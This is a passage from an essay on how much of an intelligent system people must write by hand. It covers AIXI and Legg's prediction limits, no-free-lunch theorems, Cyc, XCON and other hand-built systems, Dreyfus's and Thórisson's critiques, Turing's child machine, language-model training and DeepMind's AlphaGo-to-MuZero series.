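Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, explain that no agent gets more reward than AIXI on average across all those worlds, with simpler worlds weighted more heavily. AIXI doesn't do best in each world, though, and an agent that starts with knowledge of Earth can easily beat it here. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a self-driving car controlled by AIXI. Hutter himself compares AIXI to a newborn with essentially no knowledge of the world, and says that without a teacher, a robot with an AIXI brain would run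 out of battery.

The bigger problem is that no computer can run the formula exactly. It would have to determine which programs will eventually produce more output and which will calculate forever, and Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Researchers have built approximations, one of which learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and Pac-Man by trial and error, without being told the rules. But Genewein and colleagues warn that brute-force versions need very rapid increases in computing power to make steady gains.

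AIXI is therefore a good argument that a definition of general intelligence need not list every activity. It doesn't refute Roli and colleagues, because their claim was about systems that a computer can run, and AIXI isn't one. Someone also still has to choose what AIXI can observe, what it can do and what it is rewarded for.

### The sequence that does the opposite

A short program that computers can run might do nearly as well, but Legg showed in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) that there is a limit to this. His predictors are programs with unlimited time and memory that read the bits of a sequence so far and predict the next one. A predictor masters a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

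Take any such predictor $p$, and build a sequence by always writing the opposite of its guess:

$$x_{n+1} = 1 - p(x_1 x_2 \dots x_n).$$

Suppose the predictor starts by guessing 0 and after that always guesses that the last bit will repeat. Its first guess is 0, so the sequence starts with 1. It then guesses 1, so the next bit is 0, and then it guesses 0, so the next bit is 1. The result is 101010..., which a child could continue, but the predictor gets every bit wrong.

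A cleverer predictor would master that sequence but fail on another one. Making the predictor probabilistic doesn't help much, because the sequence can always continue with whichever bit it thinks less likely. And the contrary sequence, $\omega$, is never much more complex than the predictor, because a program for it needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for reversing each guess. If those instructions take $c$ bits, then

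$$K(\omega) \le K(p) + c.$$

Now suppose that $p$ masters every sequence with a complexity of up to $n$ bits. It doesn't master $\omega$, so $\omega$ must have a complexity of more than $n$. It follows that

$$K(p) > n - c.$$

Legg showed that a predictor that can learn to predict every sequence of complexity up to $n$ bits must itself have a complexity of about $n$ bits. He also showed that a predictor only slightly longer than $n$ bits is enough. But the predictor he constructs must include the number of programs of up to $n$ bits that keep producing output forever, and no general method can compute that number.

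The theorem shows that no short program can master *every* sequence up to some high complexity, which seems to support the objection. But a short program can still master many sequences far more complex than itself. For example, a million coin tosses repeated forever form a sequence with a complexity of about a million bits, yet a short program that looks for repetition will eventually predict it perfectly.

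Legg also found that the sequences that need complex predictors take an extremely long time to compute. If some program can produce the $n$th bit of a sequence in fewer than $2^n$ steps, at least from some point on, then a single short predictor will eventually predict that sequence without error. After seeing $n$ bits, the predictor runs every program of up to $n$ bits for $2^{n+1}$ steps and uses the first one whose output matches those bits to predict the next. It still fails on the sequence built to contradict its predictions, because that sequence takes too long to compute to meet the $2^n$ limit.

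So the theorem gives no reason to think that a learner must be long to handle the patterns of a world where things happen reasonably fast. But this short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 bits, it would need about $10^{60}$ steps to make its next guess, compared with Cotra's estimate of $10^{41}$ for all of animal evolution. The theorem doesn't settle how much longer a learner must be to work at a useful speed.

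Legg's other main result is that any consistent system of axioms rich enough to express statements like "this predictor masters every sequence of complexity up to $n$" can't prove any such statement once $n$ is large enough, although infinitely many of them are true. If it could, a program could search through all proofs until it found one for some predictor, then print that predictor. The search program would be short, because apart from a fixed amount of code it only needs to contain $n$, which takes about $\log_2 n$ bits. But the predictor would have a complexity of about $n$ bits. For large $n$, a program that short can't print something that complex, so no such proof can exist.

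Legg thought that for reasonable choices the limit would be around 1,000 bits, only about 125 characters of text. He concluded that developing very general predictors must eventually become mainly experimental. Limits on proof may also matter for the Gödel machine, a design that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. But engineers rarely need a proof that a system will master every sequence of a certain complexity. They can test it on the problems they care about, which gives weaker assurance but isn't limited by this theorem.

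### No free lunch

A learner also needs an *inductive bias*, built-in assumptions that lead it to prefer some conclusions to others that fit the same data. David Wolpert's version of the "no free lunch" theorems of the 1990s shows why. When all possible problems count equally, every learner gets the same average score on examples it hasn't seen, which is 50% for yes-or-no questions.

Ebtekar and colleagues prove a simple version by counting. Suppose an unknown rule turns each number from 0 to 18 into a number from 0 to 18. A learner finds out that it turns 4 into 4, 8 into 8 and 11 into 11, and has to guess what it does to 0. There are still 16 numbers with unknown results, so $19^{16}$ rules fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. Exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Most people would guess 0, because "leave the number unchanged" seems the natural rule. But the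 rule

$$x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11) \pmod{19}$$

fits all three examples too, and it gives 9. Nothing in the data favours one rule over the other.

The theorem counts against a general-purpose learner only if all possible rules are treated as equally likely, and almost all of them are as patternless as coin tosses. People sometimes rely on that assumption to conclude that engineers must design a separate learner for each kind of problem, which would greatly help the objection. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) shows that once simpler rules get more weight, some algorithms do better on average than others, although the ideal ones are computable only in the limit.

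Real problems do seem more likely to follow simple rules. Goldblum and colleagues took tables of data on subjects such as airline delays and online clicks, turned them into images, and gave them to neural networks designed for recognising pictures. The tables lacked the spatial structure of a photograph, but the networks still found patterns that let the researchers compress the data. They also found that GPT-3, an early language model, assigned higher probabilities to simple number sequences than to complex ones. Even language models with random settings, before any training, did too.

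This answers the claim that every subject needs its own learner, but it doesn't remove the need for a bias. A learner can't get its first bias from experience either, because learning which assumptions work is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine a population of creatures, each born with a fixed rule for turning numbers into numbers. Each day, only those with the right answer survive. If the first generation contains every possible rule in equal numbers, the survivors of three days do no better than chance on the fourth. Selection helps only if some rules were more common at the start. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that chemistry gave real evolution this uneven start, because molecules form simple computing devices more readily than complicated ones.

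So a learner must start with something built in, but that may be as general as a preference for short programs. How short a program is depends on the programming language, and a suitable language can make any rule look simple. Ebtekar and colleagues propose judging a program's length by how briefly it could be written by someone with access to everything the learner's makers already know. No rival program can then do much better unless its code contains extra information about the data.

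### Where the other bits come from

A learner can end up with far more information than anyone wrote into it. The short program that looks for repetition, for example, records a million coin tosses from the sequence it is given. If a learner retained just 100 useful bits a second from what it saw and heard, it would have Turing's billion bits in about four months. But Turing noted that a pupil who learns only from rewards and punishments gets at most about one bit of information from each. At one reward or punishment a second, a billion bits would take more than thirty years.

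Whether a practical learner can pick out the right bits is a separate matter. Genewein and colleagues think that training a large model to predict text from across the internet can count as roughly approximating Solomonoff's method, within the limits of available computing power. They consider the arguments for taking this approach much further incomplete and inconclusive, and note that current models still struggle with continual learning and robust planning. Ebtekar and colleagues report some evidence that neural networks favour functions that smaller networks could also compute, but it is unclear whether they favour short programs in general.

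It is also unclear how much of a modern learning program's design people had to supply. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, given unlimited computation to search for good predictors. They leave open how much of the transformer's design is a historical accident and how much follows from the task of predicting language.

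## How far have hand-built systems got?

Nobody has tried Turing's plan for 3,000 working years of programming, but Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat started in Texas in 1984, has come fairly close, with about 2,000 person-years of labour. It has cost about $200 million, and its knowledge base holds about 30 million statements. Cyc is the largest test so far of direct programming, and in particular of *symbolic AI*, which uses explicit rules and logical statements that people can read and usually write by hand.

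### Writing down what nobody writes down

Lenat had earlier written two programs, AM and EURISKO, that made discoveries for a while and then stopped finding anything new. He blamed their lack of common sense and decided to supply it by hand. *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) gives examples: you have to be awake to eat, you can't remember things that haven't happened yet, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, but half a table is not a table. Encyclopaedias leave such facts out because every reader knows them. Without them, a computer can't work out that "pen" means an enclosure in "the box is in the pen" and a writing tool in "the pen is in the box".

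*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how the staff found these statements. They picked pieces of text at random and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. For example, if someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but if "head" is replaced with "roof", it refers to the barn. A staff member would therefore note that horses have heads and barns don't, and then broaden the statement as far as it stayed generally true, perhaps to "animals have heads". The staff also added that a thing with a head has only one, that two horses don't share a head, and that a horse keeps the same head for life.

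The staff wrote all this in a logical language called CycL. "People love their children" becomes, in slightly simplified notation,

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\big(\text{person}(x) \wedge \text{parent}(x,y) \Rightarrow \text{loves}(x,y)\big),$$

or "for any $x$ and $y$, if $x$ is a person and $x$ is a parent of $y$, then $x$ loves $y$". Nearly every statement in Cyc holds only by default, so a more specific one can override it. Each also belongs to a context. Cyc can name several Jedi in the context of *Star Wars* and deny in the context of the real world that there are any.

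Cyc can infer facts from general rules, unlike Block's conversation machine, which is a table of answers. Its staff would have needed something like a hundred million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and the same for every other pair of the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. Instead, they gave Cyc the biologists' classification and added a rule to assume that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

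Gaps remained wherever nobody had thought to enter a fact. Cyc once concluded that a bronze statue melted into slag would still be a statue. It had a rule that bronze stays bronze whether solid or liquid, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape.

### A first step and a smile

Lenat and Marcus show how the statements work together. A person sees their daughter take her first step. Is the person smiling? Six common-sense rules are enough to reach an answer:

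1. A daughter is a child, and people love their children, so this person loves the daughter.
2. Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment, so the daughter has accomplished something significant.
3. Anyone who sees an event knows who did what, so the person knows about the accomplishment.
4. Finding out that someone you love has accomplished something significant makes you happy, so the person is happy.
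5. People smile when something makes them happy, so the person is smiling.

To prove that the person is smiling, the program adds "the person is not smiling" to the statements it has and combines statements two at a time until it reaches a contradiction. The added statement must then be false. The chain of steps also serves as an explanation of the conclusion.

Since parents don't always love their children and happy people don't always smile, the result is a strong argument, not a proof. Long chains can be much weaker. If each step holds 99% of the time, independently of the others, a chain of a hundred steps holds only about 37% of the time ($0.99^{100}$). Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often produces arguments of that length. Cyc collects arguments for and against an answer and applies further rules to choose between them, rather than multiplying probabilities. For example, a rule about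 gym teachers overrides a rule about teachers in general.

Speed was a bigger problem, because a general procedure for drawing conclusions from statements as rich as Cyc's is extremely slow. The team therefore wrote special-purpose reasoners, 20 by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One keeps a ready-made list of which things are inside which others, so it can look up whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Another balances chemical equations. When Cyc was too slow at a new job, the team showed its reasoning to human experts, asked how they avoided all those steps, and often wrote a new reasoner based on their answers.

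Lenat admitted in a footnote that he had quietly switched off Cyc's general procedure about ten years earlier, after more than a million queries in a row had reached it as a last resort and run out of time. The only effect was that Cyc sometimes ran a little faster. So in practice, Cyc's range depended on its special-purpose reasoners, which people also had to write.

### Priming the pump

Lenat meant people to write only the first part of Cyc's knowledge. He thought that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a system that knows almost nothing can't learn much. He planned to "prime the pump" with a million handwritten statements, and then, starting in the mid-1990s, Cyc would gather more by reading and by machine learning. He recalled thinking in 1984 that the project had little chance of success, but he saw no alternative. By 1995 his team had its million statements,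 and he wrote that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

The handover from people to Cyc did not happen. In 2001 Lenat still expected Cyc to absorb everything people collectively know within about ten years. In 2016 he described the project as essentially done, and MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a company called Lucid was using Cyc to build a personal assistant and to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for studies. But in 2023 Lenat and Marcus described people checking each statement by hand before adding it.

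Liu, in *Cyc* (2025), an obituary for the project, concludes that Cyc failed to reach intellectual maturity and may never do so. Liu finds no evidence that it has general intelligence, and thinks the secrecy of Cycorp, the company that runs it, made matters worse. Wolfram, in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023), calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests that Cyc's closed nature may be why it had so little influence on other researchers. Outsiders therefore can't say how good Cyc's common sense is, but they can tell from Cycorp keeping its staff that Cyc never learned to read well enough to replace them.

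Lenat and Marcus defend Cyc on different grounds. They argue that people can trust it in a way they can't trust language models, because it gives the source of every fact and rule behind an answer. They describe a medical project in which statistics had produced very noisy links between mutations and diseases. Given one such link, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, such as one leading from a mutation to early osteoporosis in about ten steps. That chain also predicted slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the patients' records.

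Lenat and Marcus also concede that Cyc's knowledge is often not broad or deep enough, that its English is worse than a chatbot's, and that it is often too slow. They propose combining it with language models. GPT-3 was asked to translate into CycL a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, and its translation wrongly represented the date as the thing doing the touching. Lenat and Marcus still thought such drafts might be good enough for Cyc to correct. This would finally give Cyc a way to learn by reading, though the language model, which is a learned system, would do much of that reading.

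Liu judges Cyc by what Lenat set out to build, and by that standard Liu is right. Lenat and Marcus argue that what Lenat did build is useful, which is compatible with Liu's verdict.

Cyc also provides a check on Turing's estimates of size and labour. His billion binary digits, divided among Cyc's 30 million statements, would allow about 33 digits each, or roughly four typed characters. Even a short CycL statement is longer than that, so Cyc passed Turing's size long ago. Either his estimate was too low or Cyc's contents are not the ones needed. In estimating the labour, he assumed that sixty people do sixty times the work of one, but Cycorp found that larger teams generally produced less in total, partly because their work no longer fitted together.

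### A program that paints without seeing

The other well-known hand-built systems were much less ambitious than Cyc, and more successful. One was AARON, a drawing program written by Harold Cohen, a painter who had represented Britain at the Venice Biennale in 1966. Cohen began work on it in the early 1970s and continued until he died in 2016. Museums exhibited its drawings.

The early AARON made abstract drawings. Cohen gave it rules about such things as closed shapes, the difference between inside and outside, and how to find room for a new figure without running into an old one. In the 1980s he added rules about people and plants: how limbs join, how far a joint bends, how a standing figure keeps its balance, and how a stem branches. The program chose among the permitted moves partly at random, so it could keep making new drawings indefinitely. It had no camera, but it kept a record of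 what it had drawn and where.

For years Cohen coloured AARON's drawings himself, because he couldn't explain how he chose colours. A painter puts down a colour, looks at it and adjusts, but AARON couldn't see what it had painted. Cohen eventually gave it rules that relied heavily on how light or dark each colour was, so that it could plan a whole colour scheme before it started painting.

Cohen supplied the subjects, the rules and the style. His program AARON produced individual pictures that he had not imagined beforehand and that people were willing to hang on walls. It moved from abstract shapes to figures, and from figures to colour, only when Cohen rewrote it. In Weitz's terms, AARON could produce new works of an existing kind, but a new kind of work had to come from Cohen. Cohen declined to call the program creative until it did something that did not result directly from what he had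 put in.

The composer David Cope started out the same way. In the early 1980s he wrote a program based on the rules of harmony as he understood them, and its music obeyed the rules but was lifeless. He then stored existing works, such as Bach's chorales, and had the program cut them into short fragments, recording where each fragment's voices went next. To compose, the program joined fragments from different chorales whose notes led into one another. It also looked for short patterns that a composer used in several works and kept them whole, so the result still sounded like that composer.

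In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon heard a piece by Bach, one in his style by the music theorist Steve Larson, and one by Cope's program. Most listeners thought Bach had written the program's piece and a computer had written Larson's.

Cope supplied the procedures for cutting, matching and joining, typed in the scores, and chose which pieces to release. Most of the rest came from Bach's music. The program is a borderline case of direct programming, since nobody wrote rules for what made its music sound like Bach. It took that from examples, although it stored them instead of adjusting its settings to fit them. The music improved when Cope stopped relying on his own rules, which counts a little against direct programming.

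### The clause Gödel left out

An ontological argument tries to prove that God exists from definitions and logic alone. The logician Kurt Gödel left a version in a manuscript of 1970, written in modal logic, which deals with what is possible and what is necessary. It starts from the idea of a "positive" property, which it doesn't define, and calls a being Godlike if it has every positive property. In a variant by another logician, Dana Scott, the argument runs roughly like this:

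1. For any property, either it or its negation is positive, but not both. Whatever a positive property entails is also positive.
2. An impossible property would entail everything, including its own negation. So no positive property is impossible.
3. Being Godlike is a positive property, so a Godlike being is possible.
4. Necessary existence is positive too, so any Godlike being would have it. With the help of a further axiom, that positive properties are necessarily positive, it follows that if a Godlike being is possible, one exists necessarily.

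Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave arguments of this kind to theorem provers, programs that search for a way to derive a statement from given axioms. Benzmüller reports in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that the provers confirmed each step of Scott's version and identified the axioms it needed. They also confirmed an unwelcome consequence of Scott's axioms: everything that is true is necessarily true, so nothing could have happened otherwise.

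Gödel's own version did worse, because it is inconsistent. His definition of necessary existence relies on the idea of an essence. For Scott, an essence of a thing is a property that the thing has and that entails all its other properties. Gödel's manuscript omits the requirement that the thing has it. Nothing can have the property of being different from itself, so that property trivially entails every property, and by Gödel's definition it is an essence of everything. But a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences, so nothing can exist necessarily. That contradicts the axiom that necessary existence is positive, since for any positive property, something could have it.

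Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that nobody noticed the inconsistency until their prover Leo-II found it automatically in 2013, some forty years after Gödel's manuscript began to circulate. They then needed a good deal of time to understand the prover's output and turn it into an argument that people could follow. The inconsistency was easy to repair by adding a clause, which Scott had already done because the clause seemed natural to him. In *Odifreddi* (2022), a thread on a logicians' mailing list, Timothy Chow calls the flaw a minor, fixable bug, and Benzmüller replies that as far as he knows nobody had found it before Leo-II.

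People supplied the axioms, definitions, logic and questions, and Leo-II added the derivations and one discovery that they had not made. This is better evidence than AARON's pictures that a hand-built system can go beyond its makers, because whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is not a matter of taste. But this kind of work is a narrow part of philosophy. Leo-II didn't come up with the notion of a positive property, or consider whether an argument that rules out chance is worth keeping.

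People still have to do some of the derivations. Benzmüller (2026), in *Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4*, turned the study into a test of 294 theorems. Six provers together proved 232 of them, with a minute for each attempt. Their results depended heavily on how people had configured them. One prover proved 101 theorems in a single mode and 213 with a set of strategies its developers had put together.

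### Ten thousand rules for assembling computers

In the late 1970s the Digital Equipment Corporation sold its VAX computers in a huge number of combinations. Someone had to check each order for missing parts and work out which cabinet each part went in and how to cable the parts together. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University interviewed the company's experts and wrote a program called R1 to do this work. The company renamed it XCON.

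XCON consisted of rules for what to do in a given situation. One of them, simplified, was: if disk drives are being assigned to data channels, a drive has no channel, and a channel that already has a drive has room for another, assign the drive to that channel. The program checked which rules fitted the current state of the order, applied one, and checked again. It rarely had to undo a step, because the experts' rules usually led to a good one the first time.

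XCON was a commercial success. It handled tens of thousands of orders, and the company estimated that it saved tens of millions of dollars a year. It grew from about 750 rules in its first working version to about 3,300 by late 1983, about 6,200 by 1987, and more than 10,000 by the end of the decade. In 1987 Elliot Soloway and colleagues reported that about half of the rules changed every year, or about a dozen every working day. They found the program increasingly difficult to change, and the company was rewriting it in a new language meant to make the rules easier to maintain.

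People gave XCON the parts list and all its information about the parts, and the program produced a correct layout for each order, often one that nobody had worked out before. It is an example of technology only in a limited sense, because it configured machines and never invented one. Each time engineers invented a new component, someone had to write more rules. XCON's maintainers could not write those rules in advance because, as Popper pointed out, nobody can list future inventions.

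### Do experts follow rules?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had argued since the 1960s that projects like these would stall, because skill does not rest on rules. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive or play chess. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed. With experience, drivers stop consulting the rules and respond to the whole situation, much as they did in similar ones before. An expert who is then asked for the rules recalls the ones beginners use, which have endless exceptions. A program made from those answers would perform like a competent learner at best.

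Dreyfus also argued that adding more rules doesn't help. Someone betting on a horse race can consider the horse's age, its past results and its jockey. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod growing by the track, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. Any fact could matter, so a program needs rules for picking out the facts that matter today, and then more rules for when to apply those rules. People, he thought, avoid this regress because they are already involved in the situation.

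As evidence, the brothers had the chess master Julio Kaplan add numbers he heard at about one a second while playing a slightly weaker master at five seconds a move. Kaplan more than held his own. But the test involved one player, and it shows only that he wasn't consciously calculating. His brain could have been following rules he didn't know about, like Turing's laws of behaviour. Dreyfus accepted that brains obey physical laws but denied that this guarantees a further set of rules, about chess or horses, for a programmer to find. He was right, but such rules could still exist.

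The hand-built systems support him in part. Cohen couldn't state how he chose colours, and the rules Cope stated produced dull music. But XCON's experts could state enough of their skill to make a valuable program, and the chemists Cycorp interviewed came up with a quick way to balance equations. Programs can also do without the expert's skill. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. From cases like this, Rich Sutton drew his "bitter lesson" that computation tends to beat built-in human knowledge.

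Dreyfus's argument is strongest against the plan of asking people what they know and writing it down, and much weaker against machines that learn, because he himself held that experts get their skill from experience.

### Eighty modules and no attention

Even if people could write every part of a mind, they would still have to put the parts together. Kristinn Thórisson, who builds AI systems, thinks hand-building fails at this step. *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.* (Thórisson, 2009) uses "constructionist" for the usual method, in which a team divides a problem into modules, writes each by hand, and decides what each module sends to the others.

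He argues from his own experience. His group built systems with more than 80 modules, most of them a few pages of code. One was a radio-show host that learned during conversations to avoid interruptions and awkward pauses. He also worked on an architecture that let Honda's ASIMO robot play board games with children. Both systems were more flexible than most because the connections between modules could change while the program ran. But each module needed its data in a particular format and could not change its own inputs and outputs much beyond what its programmer had allowed for, and removing a module broke the system.

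This matters because some abilities don't belong in any one module. Attention, in Thórisson's sense, means directing the system's resources to whatever matters most at the moment, including its own operations, so it requires access to what all the modules are doing. Drawing an analogy between a board game and a conversation requires access to the inner workings of the modules that handle each. Learning across the whole system means changing how the modules connect. A programmer can't add these abilities to a system of eighty modules by building one more, because the existing modules don't provide the access it needs, and providing it would mean rewriting them.

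The number of possible connections also grows much faster than the number of modules. With 80 modules there are

$$\frac{80 \times 79}{2} = 3{,}160$$

pairs that might affect each other. With 800 there are 319,600, about a hundred times as many, before anyone considers modules interacting in threes or fours. Thórisson's group had spent a decade on a method for building larger systems, and it did let them go further than standard methods. But he judged the improvement to be "at best linear", while the troublesome interactions grew exponentially.

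In his alternative, "constructivist" AI, systems write their own code and organise themselves from very small components whose workings they can inspect. He suggested using hundreds of thousands of these components, each no bigger than a short function. In 2009 he knew of only one system built this way, Loki, which had performed in a play in Paris in 2005. He said it showed that the approach could run on existing computers and that much work remained.

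Thórisson says that combining hand-built pieces into a general intelligence is likely to be intractable in theory as well as in practice. His evidence supports the practical claim. He openly assumes that general intelligence is too complex for traditional software methods or any future extension of them, and he discusses only two systems in detail. Cyc, with its 1,100 reasoners and unproductive large teams, adds some support from outside his laboratory. So does XCON, whose rules became harder to change as they multiplied. All of this evidence concerns how much people can write, how much of their skill they can put into words, and how many parts they can keep working together.

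This doesn't rule out that the finished program exists. Lenat's team searched a minute fraction of the possible programs, so their stopping after 2,000 person-years is weak evidence about the rest. Thórisson also thinks people may still have something to design. A system that builds itself would still need some specification of how to grow. He suggests that this could be small or medium-sized compared with the finished system, and that it could evolve, as DNA did, or come from people.

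## What changes when people write a learner instead?

Thórisson's small specification that grows into a large system resembles an idea in Turing's 1950 paper. Turing described an adult mind as the result of its state at birth, its education, and its other experience. A programmer who imitates the adult mind directly has to write down the outcome of all three. Turing proposed writing a *child machine* that imitates only the state at birth, then letting it learn the rest.

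Turing hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". If so, a program that imitated it might be short enough to write. He did not expect the first attempt to be good. The experimenter would teach the program, see how well it learned, change it and try again. This would resemble evolution, with the experimenter's judgement replacing natural selection. He expected the teaching to take about as much work as teaching a human child. He thought the methods would have to differ somewhat, because the machine might have no legs or eyes and other children would make fun of it at school. But the example of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from early childhood, persuaded him that education needs only some means of two-way communication.

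The simplest means is reward and punishment. The programmer builds the machine so that whatever it did just before a punishment becomes less likely, and whatever it did just before a reward becomes more likely. Turing tried this and taught one machine a few things, though by a method he thought too unorthodox to count as a success. At about one bit per signal, the channel is very narrow. He imagined a child who has to discover the text of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every "no". The first line, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has seven words. If each comes from a vocabulary of 10,000, the child needs about

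$$7 \times \log_2 10{,}000 \approx 93$$

well-chosen questions, and about half of them end in a blow. A teacher who reads the line aloud spares the child all of this.

Turing therefore also wanted "unemotional" channels, through which the teacher could give orders in a language. Rewards and punishments would train the machine to obey, and the teacher would then need to reward or punish it far less often. In one version, the programmer builds in a system of logic. When the teacher says "Do your homework now", the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with "Everything that teacher says is true", and starts its homework. Other orders could guide its reasoning, such as an order not to use a method once another has proved quicker. Turing thought the machine might work out some of these orders for itself.

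Someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to keep a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. The teacher of a child machine has to give that up, and Turing expected her to predict its behaviour only to some extent, particularly late in its education. He also expected the machine to make mistakes, since a skill that gave the right result with complete certainty could never be unlearned.

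### How a language model learns

A language model starts as a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetical operations whose results depend on adjustable numbers, the *parameters*. GPT-3 had 175 billion of them. They start with random values, so at first the network produces gibberish. The developers' training program then repeats these steps:

1. It takes a passage from a huge collection of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network reads the start of the passage and gives a probability to every token that could come next.
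2. The training program looks up the token that really came next. If the network gave it probability $p$, the error is $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, the same measure of surprise as for Solomonoff's method.
3. It works out how a small change in each parameter would affect the error.
4. It moves each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

In symbols, the last step is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta},$$

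where $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ is the error, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose the passage is "She put the kettle on the stove", and only three words could come last. The network gives "table" a probability of 50%, "moon" 30% and "stove" 20%, so its error is $\log_2(1/0.2) \approx 2.3$ bits. It calculates these probabilities from a score for each word. The error falls fastest if the score for "stove" rises in proportion to 0.8, the amount by which its probability fell short of 1, while the scores for "table" and "moon" fall in proportion to their probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3. The training program traces these corrections back through the network to find how each parameter contributed. It then changes the parameters only very slightly, because they also have to work for every other passage. GPT-3's training covered about 300 billion tokens.

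These steps include nothing about grammar, geography or arithmetic. But a network that has learned some arithmetic will predict what follows "17 × 3 =" better than one that hasn't, so training favours parameters that capture arithmetic.

At this stage the network only continues text, and it may well continue a question with more questions. Developers therefore train it further on good human-written answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They also give it tasks whose results a program can check, such as solving mathematical problems with known answers or writing software that has to pass tests. In one common method, the model attempts the same task several times, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The training program makes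 the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these differences. If all eight attempts fail, the model learns nothing from the task.

This is *reinforcement learning*, or learning by trial and error from rewards, and the rewards carry as little information as Turing said. An attempt thousands of tokens long may receive only a single pass or fail. A network with random parameters would hardly ever pass, so it would have almost nothing to learn from. Turing wanted to use rewards to prepare the machine for language, but developers first train the model on an enormous amount of language so that it passes often enough to learn from rewards.

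A learner can go well beyond the examples that people give it. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that proves theorems. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The paper also quotes researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who say that instead of teaching a model how to solve a problem, they "simply provide it with the right incentives".

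### What people write and what nobody writes

People still design a good deal of a language model:

- **Architecture:** the kind of network, how many layers it has, and how information about one token can affect the treatment of another.
- **Objective:** what counts as an error, and how the training program corrects it.
- **Data:** which texts go in, which to leave out, and how often to repeat them.
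- **Rewards:** which tasks to set, how to mark them, and which kinds of answer to prefer.

The first two can be short. nanoGPT, a program by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each. It can train a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2, the model OpenAI released in 2019. It relies on large software libraries, but those contain general mathematics, not facts about things like kettles. The data are far larger, but people wrote most of them for other purposes.

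Nobody writes the values of the model's parameters, so nobody writes the rules by which it makes verbs agree with their subjects, or its way of approaching a geometry problem. XCON's staff had to write more rules whenever engineers invented a component, and Cyc's staff had to enter the fact that horses have heads. Developers who want a language model to learn French don't add lines to the training program. They may need French text, and for some skills they need new tasks and new ways of marking them. Human work therefore still grows with the range of abilities, but much more slowly.

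### From AlphaGo to MuZero

The company DeepMind built a series of game-playing programs, taking human knowledge out of the learner one piece at a time. The series started with Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, Go is so subtle that no scientist had found rules of thumb that worked, so programs had to learn.

AlphaGo first learned to predict experts' moves from about 30 million positions in human games, then improved by playing against itself. To choose a move, it used *Monte Carlo tree search*, which explores possible continuations and spends more time on those that look promising. One neural network suggested moves to explore, and another estimated who was winning. In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one.

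AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games and started with nearly random play. Its search usually found better moves than its network did alone, so its training program adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had chosen and to predict the winner of each game. The improved network then made the next search stronger. After three days of training, it beat the version that had played Lee Sedol by 100 games to none.

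Later the same year, AlphaZero used this method for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Rotating or reflecting a Go board doesn't change who is winning, so AlphaGo Zero could get eight training positions out of one. AlphaZero didn't use this fact, because chess has no such symmetry: pawns move in only one direction. It still beat AlphaGo Zero by 60 games to 40. Against Elmo, a leading shogi program, it won 90 games, lost 8 and drew 2. Against the chess program Stockfish it won 28 and drew 72, while examining about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Critics thought the conditions unfair to Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games against it, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest.

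AlphaZero still needed the rules, because it had to know what position each move in its search would lead to. MuZero had to learn this as well. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, gave it three functions to learn. One turns the current position into a set of numbers, the *hidden state*. Another takes a hidden state and a possible move, and gives the next hidden state and any reward. The last estimates from a hidden state which moves are good and who will win. MuZero can then search through hidden states without consulting the game. Its training program compares these predictions with what happens over the next five moves. Apart from a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, it minimises

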